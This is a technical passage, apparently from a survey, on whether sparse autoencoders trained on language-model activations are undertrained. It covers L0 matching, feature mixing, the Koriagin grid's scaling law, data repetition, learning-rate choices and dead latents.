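The easiest remedy is to use TopK or BatchTopK and set k. With BatchTopK, measuring L0 on fresh text is still useful because the fixed threshold used after training can shift average L0 slightly. Even with k set, some SAEs are harder to train than others. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) trained SAEs with fixed k on a weather-forecasting network and found that the sparser ones took much longer to clear their dead latents, especially when they were wide. Some never cleared them all. A training budget that is ample for one combination of width and k may be too small for another, so a test for undertraining has to compare budgets within each combination.

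For SAEs with a sparsity penalty, the experimenter can retune the penalty at every training budget to keep sparsity fixed. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) illustrates the work involved, although it compared designs at a single budget of about 500 million tokens. To aim for six levels of L0 from 50 to 820, the experimenters set k for TopK and BatchTopK and a target L0 for JumpReLU, but they needed a grid of six penalties for each design with an L1 penalty. Repeating such a grid at five training budgets would take 30 runs per design.

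A penalty on the distance from a target L0 avoids most of this search. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* uses such a penalty, with the original SAE's L0 as the target. Most of the reported SAEs had an L0 within 1% of the target, and none exceeded it by more than 1%. By Gao and colleagues' formula, a 1% difference in L0 changes the error by about 0.14% at k = 32 and 32,768 latents, which is small enough to ignore in most comparisons.

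The experimenter can also train several SAEs at each budget and interpolate to a common L0. Gao and colleagues did this to compare TopK at L0 = 128 with designs that can't set L0 exactly. They drew straight lines between neighbouring runs on a plot of log error against log L0. The example below uses made-up numbers for four SAEs of the same width.

| Penalty | 500M tokens: L0 | 500M tokens: error | 2B tokens: L0 | 2B tokens: error |
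|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 0.340 | 50 | 0.320 |
| Low | 90 | 0.280 | 110 | 0.262 |

At the same penalty, the longer runs look about 6% better. To compare them at L0 = 64, take the slope between the two short runs:

slope = ln(0.280/0.340) / ln(90/40) = −0.239

error at 64 = 0.340 × (64/40)^(−0.239) = 0.304

The same calculation for the long runs gives a slope of −0.254 and an error of 0.320 × (64/50)^(−0.254) = 0.301. At a fixed L0, four times the training lowered the error by about 1%. The rest of the apparent gain came from the rise in L0.

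The logarithms matter because error falls steeply at low L0 and then flattens. A straight line on ordinary axes ignores this curve and would put the short runs at 0.311 instead of 0.304, a mistake twice the size of the gain. The runs should lie on both sides of the target and fairly close to it, because even the logarithmic plot is only approximately straight.

An SAE with plain TopK should be judged at the k it was trained with. When Gao and colleagues changed k after training, the error kept improving for values slightly above the training k and then got much worse, which they describe as a sort of overfitting to k. They could prevent this by adding a second reconstruction loss at 4k with a weight of one eighth, but this slightly increased the error at k itself.

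### Equal FLOPs and equal width

Many papers on new SAE designs match training compute instead of width. Whether this is reasonable depends on the question. Switch SAEs are a good example because the result reverses depending on which of the two is matched. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) splits an SAE into N smaller ones, called experts, and uses a small routing network to send each activation to only one of them. At the same width, this divides the training FLOPs per activation by about N. On GPT-2 Small, a TopK SAE with 24,576 latents needs about 226 million FLOPs per activation, while a Switch SAE of the same width with 16 experts needs about 14 million.

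Mudide and colleagues trained both TopK and Switch SAEs for about 820 million tokens. In the comparison at equal FLOPs, each Switch SAE expert was as large as the whole TopK SAE, so eight experts had 196,608 latents in total. The Switch SAEs had lower error across the tested L0 range of 8 to 128. At k = 32, they could often match a TopK SAE's error with about a tenth of the compute.

When Switch and TopK SAEs had the same total width of 24,576 latents, TopK SAEs had the higher explained variance, by a margin that depended on the site. At layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with eight experts and k = 64, explained variance was 0.989 for TopK and 0.987 for Switch on the residual stream, but 0.846 and 0.803 on the attention output. Duplication explains part of the gap. An expert can't use another expert's latents, so several experts have to learn the same concept. Between 5% and 10% of the latents in Switch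 SAEs had a near copy elsewhere in the dictionary, while TopK SAEs had practically none.

The equal-FLOPs result, which favours Switch SAEs, is the relevant one for someone who wants the lowest error from a fixed amount of compute. It is weak evidence about undertraining, because the Switch SAEs had up to eight times as many latents, and each latent had less training. At k = 32, an average latent in the TopK SAE was active about 1.1 million times during the run, compared with about 130,000 times in the Switch SAE with eight full-sized experts. The extra width more than made up for the reduced training per latent. To test whether different training would have improved a given dictionary, one has to hold its width and L0 fixed and change only the training.

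### Is a matched L0 a fair L0?

People who compare SAEs at the same L0 assume that the one with lower error is better. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial activations, where they knew the right answer. They defined 50 features with perpendicular directions, and made some tend to appear together and others tend to exclude each other. The true L0, the average number of features present in an activation, was about 11.

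An SAE with 50 latents and an L0 of 11 learned all the true features exactly. With an L0 of 18, it learned many of them and mixed the rest together. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of several features, but the SAE's mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built by hand from the true features at the same L0. Choosing between these two by error at matched L0 would therefore mean rejecting the correct dictionary.

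Chanin and Garriga-Alonso explain why with an example that has two features, each of length 1, and an SAE that may use one latent at a time. Feature 1 appears alone on 40% of tokens, both features appear together on another 40%, and neither appears on the remaining 20%. The table compares a latent that points exactly along feature 1 with one that mixes the features in the proportion 0.6 to 0.4.

| Token contains | Share of tokens | Error, true latent | Error, mixed latent |
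|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 alone | 40% | 0 | 0.308 |
| Both features | 40% | 1 | 0.077 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.154 |

The true latent has to leave out feature 2 whenever both features are present. The mixed latent captures most of both, with moderate error when feature 1 appears alone. Here the second latent points along feature 2, which never appears alone. If it pointed halfway between the two features and the first latent stayed on feature 1, the error would be zero. The best dictionary for reconstruction therefore has one latent for feature 1, one for the two features together, and none for feature 2 by itself.

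They also prove a more general result for a simplified SAE without biases. Suppose a latent is active on a token where another feature is present but left out by the sparsity limit. Tilting the active latent slightly towards the missing feature lowers the error on that token in proportion to the tilt, but raises the error on other tokens only in proportion to the square of the tilt. A small enough tilt therefore always lowers the total error, so training moves away from the true features even if it starts there. In an experiment with five features and a true L0 of 2, they started an SAE at the correct solution with an L0 of 1.8, and training made it worse.

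The proof implies that any two features that sometimes appear together will mix, but in the trained SAEs, uncorrelated features did not mix, and features that tend to exclude each other mixed with a negative sign. This is probably because trained SAEs have biases, which account for the average presence of each feature and leave only the correlations for the SAE to exploit.

If L0 is too low, more training can't repair the mixed latents, though it may lower the error by finding a better mixture. Even raising L0 later may not help. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised L0 gradually from 2 to 11, many latents were still wrong, whereas lowering it from 20 to 11 gave the correct features. Two penalised runs can therefore finish at the same L0 with different dictionaries if L0 dipped too low during one of them.

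### Choosing L0 for a real model

A real language model comes with no list of true features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the dictionary. If many latents contain a bit of the same feature, their writing directions become more alike. To measure this, they average the absolute cosine similarity between every pair of writing directions. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0.

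They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, two small open models from Google and Meta. In both, the average similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can recognise a labelled concept from a few latents, also worked best near 200. Most of the open SAEs they surveyed on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue, have an L0 below 100. They conclude that the L0 of most SAEs in use is too low.

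The evidence is fairly good for the layers they tested, but the general claim goes beyond that evidence. They say the similarity measure is better at ruling out a bad L0 than at finding the best one, since its minimum can be broad. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma 2 2B, some latents seemed to be active too often and others too rarely, so a single best value may not exist. The argument also depends on activations being sparse sums of directions. If part of an activation has some other form, its true L0 is unclear.

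Some of the weakness at low L0 could also come from undertraining. All the SAEs in the 32,768-latent sweep trained on 500 million tokens, so an average latent was active about 300,000 times during training at an L0 of 20, compared with 3 million times at an L0 of 200. The artificial experiments show that mixing happens even without undertraining, but not how much of the effect in language models is due to undertraining. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) offers a larger artificial test, with 16,384 known features and a true L0 of 34, where researchers could vary L0 and training length separately.

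Gao and colleagues' earlier results on GPT-2 Small partly support a higher L0. As k rose, their probes for known concepts improved, and removing a single latent affected fewer of the model's predictions. Both trends reversed at very high k. But simple explanations based on token patterns fitted the latents less well as k rose, so an L0 that is too low for probing may suit someone who wants latents that are easy to describe.

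Since nobody knows the right L0 for a given model, comparing training budgets at several values is safer than comparing them at one. For Gemma 2 2B, the values could be 50, 100, 200 and 400. If longer training lowers the error only at 50, the SAE may only have found better mixtures of features, while a gain at 200 is more likely to reflect better latents. The right range also depends on width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for their 50 features, the best L0 dropped from 11 to about 7.6, because the SAE could represent only the more common features. Two SAEs of different widths can therefore have the same L0 but be at different distances from the best L0 for their width.

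## What more training buys at fixed width and sparsity

People have suggested that SAEs are undertrained since at least 2024, when a forum post described an SAE trained on OthelloGPT, a small language model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Simple supervised classifiers can read the contents of the board from the model's activations, and the SAE had rediscovered 9 of 180 such classifiers. A commenter replied that the SAE might be "substantially undertrained" and that using 10 or 100 times more data would not be unreasonable. The evidence was that a plot of unexplained variance against L0 was not the straight line expected on logarithmic axes, and that a run with four passes over the data had done much better than the one-pass runs. The post's author later raised the count to 33 by using separate encoder and decoder weights and earlier layers, which left open whether longer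 training would help.

The most direct evidence on that question comes from 96 BatchTopK SAEs that Koriagin and colleagues trained on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B. The runs cover four widths, three training budgets and eight levels of data repetition, all with k = 32. Each SAE had its own complete learning-rate schedule, with a warm-up over the first tenth of the run and a decay to nearly zero at the end. This makes comparing short and long runs fairer than comparing checkpoints of a single long run, where the early checkpoints still have a high learning rate.

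### Ten times the training

The table gives the best EV that Koriagin and colleagues observed at each width and budget. The last two columns show the gains as a share of the variance left unexplained before the extra training.

| Latents | EV, 128M | EV, 640M | EV, 1.28B | Error removed, 128M to 1.28B | Error removed, 640M to 1.28B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.6393 | 0.6522 | 0.6530 | 3.8% | 0.2% |
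| 32,000 | 0.6610 | 0.6803 | 0.6810 | 5.9% | 0.2% |
| 64,000 | 0.6648 | 0.6995 | 0.7030 | 11.4% | 1.2% |
| 128,000 | 0.6730 | 0.7110 | 0.7197 | 14.3% | 3.0% |

Ten times as much training removed about 4% of the error at the smallest width and 14% at the largest. The two narrower SAEs had almost stopped improving by 640 million activations. Running the same recipe for longer does almost nothing for them, so they are undertrained only in the sense that a different recipe might do better. The widest SAE was still improving when its longest run ended, and Koriagin and colleagues attribute its lower EV at 640 million to incomplete training.

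The 14% gain can exceed the 12% limit from Gao and colleagues' compute-optimal curve because that limit assumes compute is split well between the number of latents and the amount of training. Here, 128,000 latents are too many for a budget of 128 million.

The benefit of extra width also depends on training. Going from 16,000 to 128,000 latents raised EV by 0.034 with 128 million activations, and by about twice as much, 0.067, with 1.28 billion. Comparing widths after little training will therefore underestimate the benefit of wider SAEs.

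One way to guess how much the widest SAE would gain from a longer run is to count examples per latent. With 32 latents active on each token, an average latent in the 128,000-latent SAE was active roughly 300,000 times during the longest run. An average latent in the 16,000-latent SAE was active about 250,000 times during the shortest run, and training that SAE ten times as long gained 3.8%. If examples per latent were all that mattered, the wide SAE would have about as much left to gain. It may have less if Gao and colleagues' exponent of 0.65 for tokens to convergence applies here, because an SAE eight times as wide would then need only 3.9 times the tokens. If 640 million activations are enough for 16,000 latents, about 2.5 billion should be enough for 128,000. That is only twice the longest budget in the grid, so one more run could test this estimate.

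### New activations and repeated ones

A training budget can consist of entirely new activations or of several passes over a smaller stored set, called a buffer. At each width and budget, Koriagin and colleagues varied the buffer size from the full budget, used once, down to 1/128 of it, used 128 times.

Very small buffers gave poor results. With 128 million training activations, only 1 million of them unique, EV stayed between 0.580 and 0.587 at the three smaller widths, so extra width barely helped. For the narrowest SAE, replacing the repeats with new activations raised EV more than four times as much as training ten times longer did.

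However, the benefit of new activations soon runs out. Koriagin and colleagues call a buffer large enough if training on it gives an EV within 0.005 of the best on the same curve. At the largest budget, the smallest such buffers they tested held 20, 40, 80 and 160 million activations for the four widths, so training made 64, 32, 16 and 8 passes over them. The required size is proportional to width, at about 1,200 unique activations per latent. (Neighbouring buffer sizes differed by a factor of two, so the true thresholds could be almost half as large.) An average latent is active on about 39,000 of the activations in such a buffer. For the three narrower SAEs, the required buffer was the same at a budget of 640 million, so it seems to depend on the dictionary rather than on the length of training.

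By this measure, the Othello SAE doesn't look short of data. It had 1,024 latents and was trained for four passes over activations from 52 turns in each of 100,000 games, or about 5,000 activations per latent in each pass. About 12% of its latents were active at a time, so an average latent was active about 2.5 million times, as often as in Koriagin and colleagues' narrowest SAE after its longest run. The comparison is loose because the models and the kinds of SAE are so different, and the gain from four passes suggests that one pass was too short. Still, the comparison gives some reason to doubt that training on 100 times more data would have recovered the missing board directions.

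The tolerance of 0.005 is small compared with the EV lost with a tiny buffer, but larger than the gain from the last doubling of training at every width except the largest. Doubling the training of a 64,000-latent SAE raises EV by 0.0035, and using the smallest buffer that passes the test could lower it by more than that. With a stricter tolerance of 0.0025 and a budget of 640 million, the required buffers were 40, 80, 80 and 160 million, so the neat doubling also depends partly on the tolerance chosen.

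To put new and repeated activations on one scale, Koriagin and colleagues convert each run into an effective number of activations. They borrowed the formula from work on language models trained repeatedly on limited text:

N_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of unique activations and R is the number of repeats after the first pass, so a buffer used eight times has R = 7. Each repeat is assumed to be worth less than the one before, with the value of the r-th repeat falling as e^(−r/R*), where R* sets how quickly it falls. Integrating this value over the repeats gives the formula. While R is much smaller than R*, repeats are nearly as good as new activations. When R is much larger, N_eff levels off at U × (1 + R*), and further passes add almost nothing.

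In the fit to the 96 runs, R* falls as width increases, from about 24 at 16,000 latents to 17 at 32,000, 12 at 64,000 and 8 at 128,000. Letting R* vary with width improved the fit by 77 points on the Akaike criterion, which penalises extra parameters. This is strong evidence that R* depends on width. A likely reason is that wider SAEs use their extra latents for rarer concepts, and a small buffer has few examples of those.

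If the widest SAE is trained on 1.28 billion activations, counting repeats, with a buffer of 160 million, each activation appears eight times and the run is equivalent to training on about 910 million new activations. With a buffer of 10 million, each appears 128 times and the run is equivalent to only about 90 million. A training budget quoted without the number of unique activations can overstate the useful training by more than a factor of ten.

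### Splitting the remaining error

With the effective count, Koriagin and colleagues could describe the whole grid by one law:

EV = E∞ − A × n^(−α) − B × N_eff^(−β)

E∞ is the EV the law predicts for unlimited width and training. The term with n is the EV lost from having too few latents, and the term with N_eff is the EV lost from too little training or too few unique activations. The fitted values are E∞ = 0.760, A = 0.328, α = 0.486, B = 0.440 and β = 0.477.

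These coefficients work if n is in thousands of latents and N_eff is in millions of activations. For 16,000 latents trained on 1 million unique activations 128 times, N_eff is 24.9 and the law gives an EV of 0.5798, against a measured 0.5801. For 64,000 latents trained on the same data, it gives 0.5851, against a measured 0.5860. If n and N_eff were counted in single latents and single activations, both losses would be almost zero across the grid, which is wrong.

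Subtracting the EV from 1 splits the unexplained variance into three parts. The table does this for three SAEs trained without repeats.

| Part of the error | 16,000 latents, 1.28B | 128,000 latents, 128M | 128,000 latents, 1.28B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remains at unlimited width and training | 0.2400 | 0.2400 | 0.2400 |
| Too few latents | 0.0853 | 0.0310 | 0.0310 |
| Too little training | 0.0145 | 0.0435 | 0.0145 |
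| Total predicted | 0.3398 | 0.3145 | 0.2855 |
| Total measured | 0.3470 | 0.3270 | 0.2803 |

According to the law, the floor accounts for 84% of the widest SAE's reconstruction error after its longest run, width for 11% and training for 5%. If this is right, training that SAE indefinitely would remove only 5% of its error. The floor is specific to this layer and to k = 32.

### How far to trust the split

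The training term is small enough that errors in the law matter. The fit's typical error is 0.0048 in EV over the whole grid. For the widest SAE, it is 0.0081 at the smallest budget and 0.0052 at the largest. The latter is more than a third of the training term.

The law also errs systematically, overstating the benefit of longer training for narrow SAEs and understating it for wide ones. Because it adds the width and training terms, it predicts the same gain at every width, provided the activations are all new. Going from 128 million to 1.28 billion activations should raise EV by 0.029, but the measured gains, from the narrowest SAE to the widest, were 0.014, 0.020, 0.038 and 0.047. At 16,000 latents, the law still predicts a further gain of 0.0145 from training, although the last doubling of the budget added 0.0008.

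One can avoid this problem by fitting a separate curve, P − b × N^(−c), through the three budgets at each width. Here P is the EV after unlimited training, and it is about 0.653, 0.681, 0.706 and 0.739 for the four widths. By this estimate, longer training could remove less than 1% of the error in each of the three narrower SAEs and 7% in the widest.

Three points determine such a curve exactly, so they can't show whether it has the right shape. The curve is also very sensitive to noise. If the last EV of the widest SAE were 0.001 lower, its remaining gain would fall from 7% to 5%, and if it were 0.001 higher, the gain would rise to 10%. Koriagin and colleagues ran each configuration once, so their grid doesn't show whether a new random seed would shift the EV by that much. The limit of 0.739 may also be too high. It implies that the step from 64,000 to 128,000 latents is worth more than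 the two doublings before it, whereas the gain from width usually shrinks. If the gains at convergence shrank smoothly, the limit would be near 0.727 and the remaining gain about 3%.

None of these estimates is good enough to rely on alone, but they all fall between 3% and 10%. Longer training with this recipe would remove a quarter of the widest SAE's error only if something fairly surprising happened, such as a sudden improvement after a long flat stretch.

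It is less certain how much of the error comes from limited width and how much from the floor. At the largest budget, successive doublings of width raised EV by 0.028, 0.022 and 0.017. If these gains keep shrinking at the same rate, EV tends towards 0.776 and the widest SAE loses 0.057 from having too few latents, nearly twice the 0.031 in the law. An eightfold range of widths is a narrow basis for extrapolating to infinite width. However, how much the SAE would gain from longer training does not depend on where the floor lies.

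Koriagin and colleagues also tested the law on runs left out of the fit. A fit to the smallest and largest budgets predicted results at the middle one with a typical error of 0.0031. A fit to the three narrower widths predicted the widest SAE's results well at 1.28 billion activations but less well at the smaller budgets. These weaker predictions fit the pattern above, because narrow SAEs that have nearly converged provide little information about how a wide one behaves before it converges.

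Refitting the grid's results can't fill two gaps. All the runs have k = 32, so they can't show whether a less sparse SAE needs more or less training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results suggest that k = 32 may be low enough that the SAE mixes features, in which case some of the gain could come from better mixtures. Koriagin and colleagues also did not splice the reconstructions back into Llama, so the grid has no measure of how much they damage the model's performance.

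### Other layers, models and activation rules

Koriagin and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment in other settings. Each repeat varied the buffer at a single training budget, so the repeats test the result about repeated activations much better than the result about longer training.

With 32,000 latents and 1.28 billion activations, the best EV was 0.713 at layer 5 of Llama and 0.697 at layer 25, compared with 0.681 at layer 15. For three sizes of Qwen3, which were tested with TopK SAEs instead, the best EV ranged from 0.743 for the 8-billion-parameter model to 0.796 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. In every case, EV rose with the number of unique activations and then flattened. When Koriagin and colleagues kept the exponents from the main grid and refitted only the levels, the curves fit with errors below 0.001. All of these SAEs had the same width, so the fit doesn't show how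 width affects training needs in other models.

The activation rule did not change the required buffer size. At 640 million activations and 32,000 latents, BatchTopK, TopK and JumpReLU all levelled off at 40 million unique activations, despite JumpReLU's higher L0.

The kind of text mattered a little more. At the same width and budget, SAEs trained on Python code also needed 40 million unique activations, but those trained on mathematical text needed 80 million. Without repeats, the EV was 0.7155 for code and 0.6673 for mathematics, each measured on text of the same kind.

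They also ran SAEBench on 24 of the SAEs, with eight buffer sizes at each of the three smaller widths and a budget of 640 million. Sparse probing scores barely changed with buffer size. Automated interpretability scores, which measure how well a language model's description of a latent predicts where it is active, were high throughout. They came close to their best at 40 million unique activations for the narrowest SAE and 160 million for the other two. Feature absorption got slightly worse with more unique activations at 32,000 and 64,000 latents. Absorption happens when a general latent, such as one for words starting with S, fails to activate on some of those words because a more specific latent activates instead. More varied data therefore improved reconstruction but not every other measure.

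### Other sweeps over training length

Most other evidence comes from papers in which training length is a side issue. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper on language-model SAEs, reports training on 5 to 50 million activations for one to three passes, with larger dictionaries taking longer to converge. One run took less than an hour on a single GPU. The paper also plots unexplained variance against sparsity for different numbers of passes.

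Karvonen and colleagues evaluated 16,000-latent TopK and ReLU SAEs at checkpoints of 5, 15, 50, 150 and 500 million tokens. On many SAEBench metrics, the SAEs reached most of their final performance by 50 million tokens and improved slowly afterwards. They caution that small numerical gains can still bring large qualitative improvements, and that larger dictionaries may warrant more training.

This agrees with Koriagin and colleagues' law better than it might seem to. For 16,000 latents, the law gives an EV of 0.607 after 50 million new activations and 0.652 after 500 million. The SAE has reached 93% of its final EV at the first point, yet the next 450 million activations remove about 12% of the remaining error. "Most of the performance" and "a noticeable share of the error" can describe the same curve. (The two groups used different language models, so the numbers are only illustrative.)

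Karvonen and colleagues report that absorption gets worse with width for most SAE designs, and they suggest feature splitting as the cause. But they trained SAEs of all widths on the same amount of data, so their widest SAEs, with 65,000 latents, had the least training per latent. In Koriagin and colleagues' grid, an SAE of about that width gained only 1.2% from training beyond 640 million activations, so undertraining is unlikely to have distorted Karvonen and colleagues' reconstruction scores much. It is harder to judge whether undertraining affected absorption, because absorption doesn't track reconstruction.

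*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* covers a similar range, comparing SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. On Gemma 2 2B, loss recovered was only modestly below the reference at 5 million and generally very close to it at 25 and 50 million, though this score makes differences in damage look smaller. The latents changed far more than the score. The share with a strict one-to-one match in the reference SAE rose from 2% at 5 million activations to 29% at 50 million.

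That experiment is hard to interpret as a test of training length. According to the paper, every budget used the same number of optimisation steps, and each activation was used only once. Both can be true of a run on 5 million activations only if its batches were a hundredth of the normal size. If the batch size stayed the same, the small-budget runs had fewer steps as well as less data, and the results mix the two effects. Koriagin and colleagues' grid separates these effects.

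In the same experiments, keeping activations that lie far from one another gave lower loss recovered than keeping a random selection, and the gap was clearest at small budgets. For good reconstruction, a buffer therefore has to be varied and also contain common activations about as often as the model produces them.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) has the most useful sweep for reconstruction damage. It compares SAEs trained on 50,000, 200,000, 400,000 and 800,000 text samples at layer 6 of a language model, and plots the rise in cross-entropy against L0. For ordinary SAEs, 50,000 samples were clearly too few, but the differences between 200,000 and 800,000 were minimal. A shift in sparsity can't explain this result, because the comparison uses whole curves of damage against L0. The result suggests that damage levels off with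 training much as reconstruction error does, at least in one layer and over a fourfold range of training samples.

Unlike the other SAEs in that sweep, end-to-end SAEs kept improving up to 800,000 samples, though each increase helped less. Their training objective measures how the reconstruction changes the language model's output, either alone or together with the distance between activations. A training length that is sufficient for one objective can therefore be too short for another.

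Google DeepMind's large public suites don't isolate the effect of longer training because they change width and training length together. According to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), the first Gemma Scope suite used 4 billion tokens for SAEs with 16,000 latents, 8 billion for widths from 32,000 to 524,000, and 16 billion for a million latents. The widest SAE had about 64 times as many latents as the narrowest and was trained on four times as many tokens. If 640 million tokens were enough at 16,000 latents, as in Koriagin and colleagues' grid, then by Gao and colleagues' exponent a million latents would need about 10 billion. By that rough estimate, both the narrowest and the widest SAEs in the suite had enough training, but they were JumpReLU SAEs for a different language model and may have needed more.

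The newer suite, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), has the same limitation here. It sweeps width and target L0 on Google's Gemma 3 models and reports the rise in the language model's loss, which was smaller for wider SAEs and higher L0s. The release includes SAEs that differ only in their random seed, for one combination of width and L0 in each set. Measuring how much their EVs differ would give a first indication, missing from the 96-run grid, of whether a gap of 0.001 or 0.005 is larger than the variation between seeds.

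Many researchers use budgets far below those of the suites. *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a change to how SAEs learn, reports its main comparisons after 50 million tokens, with up to 65,000 latents. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* uses the same budget for its own BatchTopK SAEs and evaluates them alongside Gemma Scope SAEs that had at least 80 times as much training. Under Koriagin and colleagues' law, short training lowers EV by 0.068 after 50 million new activations and by 0.023 after 500 million. The difference of 0.045 is about as large as the whole benefit of giving their widest SAE ten times as much training.

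A method that learns faster can look better at 50 million tokens even if a slower one would eventually reach the same error. *Aligned Training* tests for this by repeating the comparison at 500 million tokens, where its SAEs still had better reconstruction than the SAEBench checkpoints.

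## How the training recipe changes the result at the same compute

The narrower SAEs that Koriagin and colleagues trained had almost stopped improving by 640 million activations. A plateau like that shows the lowest error one training recipe can reach, which may be well above the lowest error possible at that width and L0. Their main grid uses one optimiser, schedule and batch size, so it can't show whether another recipe would have levelled off at a lower error. Some changes to the recipe need almost no extra compute and help more than a tenfold increase in training did in that grid.

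### How a curve goes flat too early

After each batch, training moves the SAE's weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error on that batch. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Because a batch is only a sample of the data, the direction is partly noise, and close to the best solution it is mostly noise. The weights then jitter around that solution instead of settling on it, and the error stops falling.

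A single weight w with a best value of 0 and a loss of w²/2 is enough to show this. At each step, the optimiser sees the true gradient w plus noise of variance s², multiplies the sum by the learning rate η and subtracts the result from w. After many steps, the variance of w settles at

variance = η s² / (2 − η)

With s² = 1, a learning rate of 0.1 leaves a variance of 0.053, and a rate of 0.025 leaves 0.013. The lower rate levels off at about a quarter of the excess loss, but it needs 182 steps to cover 99% of the starting distance, compared with 44 for the higher rate. A larger batch lowers s² and so also reduces the jitter. (Nearly everyone trains SAEs with Adam, which rescales each step using recent gradients, so the exact numbers don't carry over.)

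Gao and colleagues found a tradeoff of this kind in real SAEs. The learning rate that gave the lowest error at convergence, L(N), was about a quarter of the rate that gave the lowest error for a fixed amount of compute, L(C). If someone tunes the rate on short runs and then uses it for a long one, the error will probably level off too high, and they may conclude that the SAE has converged.

The best learning rate also depends on width. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the largest rate that still converged shrank as 1/√n, where n is the number of latents, so going from 16,000 to 128,000 latents would divide it by 2.8. A study that uses one rate at every width may therefore set it too high for the wide SAEs, or so low that the narrow ones train needlessly slowly. Gao and colleagues chose the rates for their large runs by extrapolating from sweeps on small SAEs. Their 16-million-latent autoencoder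 was 256 times as wide as the widest SAE in the sweep described earlier, so the rule implies a rate 16 times lower.

### Schedules, batches and optimisers

Recipes differ on whether to lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which is meant to give fast early progress without the jitter. Gao and colleagues tried several decay schedules and found no consistent reduction in the number of tokens to convergence, so they kept the rate constant. Many later recipes use decay. According to *Training SAEs*, a practitioner's guide by Stevens last updated in November 2025, Anthropic lowers the rate linearly to zero over the last 20% of training. Stevens himself uses a short warm-up, then lowers the rate along a cosine curve for the rest of the run. *SynthSAEBench* decays the rate over the final third of training, and *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* over the final fifth.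 One exception is *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), which keeps the rate constant after warm-up, although it copies its warm-up from a software library that also has a decay.

Two other parts of Gao and colleagues' recipe may explain why learning-rate decay helped them so little. They kept a running average of the weights over roughly the last thousand steps, which cancels much of the jitter. Most of their runs also used batches of 131,072 tokens, 32 times the 4,096 that is common elsewhere, which reduced the noise in each step. Their finding may not hold for training with small batches and no averaging. They still listed learning-rate scheduling among the likely improvements, and they noticed that decay reduced the number of dead latents.

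Learning-rate decay makes a plateau harder to interpret, because progress slows as the steps get smaller, even if there is more to learn. For example, *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) trains transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a component's output from its input, on Qwen3-8B. The learning rate falls linearly to a tenth of its peak over 3.2 billion tokens, a budget chosen because the reconstruction loss had levelled off by then. Comparing complete runs of different lengths, as Koriagin and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

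Batch size and gradient clipping mainly affect how fast an SAE learns, so they change L(C) far more than L(N). A budget of 500 million activations gives 122,000 steps with batches of 4,096 but only 3,800 with batches of 131,072. The large-batch run could still be far from convergence when the budget runs out, even if both runs would eventually reach the same error. Gradient clipping let Gao and colleagues use higher learning rates on GPT-4, where training otherwise became unstable.

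A different optimiser could have a much larger effect. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities the model assigns, rather than by how far the weights move. On artificial data with known features, an SAE that used this measure both to compute its latents and to learn its weights recovered the features better after 1,000 updates than two more conventional variants did after 100,000. The paper tuned each variant separately, but all of them are versions of its own design and the scores measure feature recovery, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary TopK SAE would reach a lower reconstruction error.

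### Dead latents and effective width

If a latent is never among the k largest, its weights get no learning signal from the reconstruction loss, so it tends to stay inactive. In Gao and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 Small, with 2 million latents and k = 32, up to 90% of the latents died without countermeasures. In their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents and used countermeasures, only 7% were dead.

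An SAE with 2 million latents, 90% of them dead, has an effective width of about 200,000. Gao and colleagues' formula for converged GPT-4 autoencoders gives a rough idea of what this costs. At k = 32, it predicts an error of 0.403 for 210,000 latents and 0.339 for 2.1 million. Reviving the dead latents would therefore remove about 16% of the error, slightly more than Koriagin and colleagues' widest SAE gained from ten times the training. With 7% of 16 million latents dead, the loss is less than half a percent. (These figures apply a GPT-4 formula to a dead-latent rate from GPT-2 Small, so only their rough size is meaningful.)

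Gao and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to two countermeasures. They start each latent with its reading direction parallel to its writing direction, which also lowers the error substantially. They also add an auxiliary loss, called AuxK, that gives dead latents something to learn:

1. Flag every latent that has been silent for 10 million tokens.
2. Compute the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, e = x − x̂.
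3. Reconstruct e using only the flagged latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them.
4. Add the squared error of that reconstruction to the main loss, with a weight of 1/32.

The auxiliary loss adds about 10% to the compute. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) measured the effect of a similar loss on SAEs trained on text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole passages. With 9,216 latents and k = 64, the loss reduced the average number of dead latents over three seeds from 2,713 to 38. At k = 256, only 374 latents died without the loss, so it helps most when SAEs are very sparse.

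*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) notes that the auxiliary loss can miss dead latents with negative pre-activations, because a ReLU in the auxiliary path sets them to zero and blocks the gradient. The paper's method lets a small negative signal through instead. In an artificial test, this restored the gradient to latents that had none.

The number of dead latents changes during a run, which complicates the test for undertraining. In Gao and colleagues' GPT-2 runs with either countermeasure, the number rose sharply at first and then generally fell. A longer run at a fixed nominal width can therefore improve partly because fewer of its latents are dead. Training does produce this improvement, but a better starting point might produce it in much less time.

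### Starting in the right directions

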